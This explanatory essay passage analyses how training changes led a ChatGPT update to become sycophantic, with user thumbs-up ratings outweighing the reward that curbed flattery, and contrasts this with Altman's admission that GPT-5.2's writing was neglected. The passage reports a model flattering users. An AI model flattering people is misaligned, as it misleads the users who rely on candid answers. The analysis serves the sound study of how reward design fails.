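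The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how memory was used and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers, a tendency Sharma and colleagues had already found in raters' choices. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

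Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes can combine to cause a problem that testing each one separately would not reveal. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original reward scores a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.12 in favour of flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 with one change and by 0.06 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favour it.

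OpenAI tested the combined update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It chose to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts.

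The user trial was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the reward in training and the score in the trial.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

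This incident fits the definition of neglect fairly well, because users liked the model but it did worse than the previous version on a goal in OpenAI's guidelines. It is also the clearest public case in which a developer names human feedback as part of the cause. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare the two models.

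OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it built the primary signal that restrained flattery, so the account also doesn't support a simple contrast between learned and hand-written rewards. If that signal also came from human judgments, one kind of human feedback supported the secondary goal of avoiding flattery until another kind outweighed it.

### Writing quality in GPT-5.2

OpenAI has admitted to another loss, which had a different cause. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, a questioner raised complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, released in 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had got the writing wrong. He said it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on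 one thing and neglect another".

Altman was describing how a company with limited resources chose its priorities. He didn't blame human feedback or any other part of the reward, or say that GPT-5.2 had lost an ability during training. Comparing it with GPT-4.5 can't show such a loss, because the two are separate releases and OpenAI hasn't published a test of GPT-5.2 at successive stages of training.

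Users could see both of these faults, and OpenAI explained them after users reacted. A small loss of accuracy on an obscure subject might never cause complaints, so developers' admissions probably under-represent the secondary goals that are hardest for people to judge.
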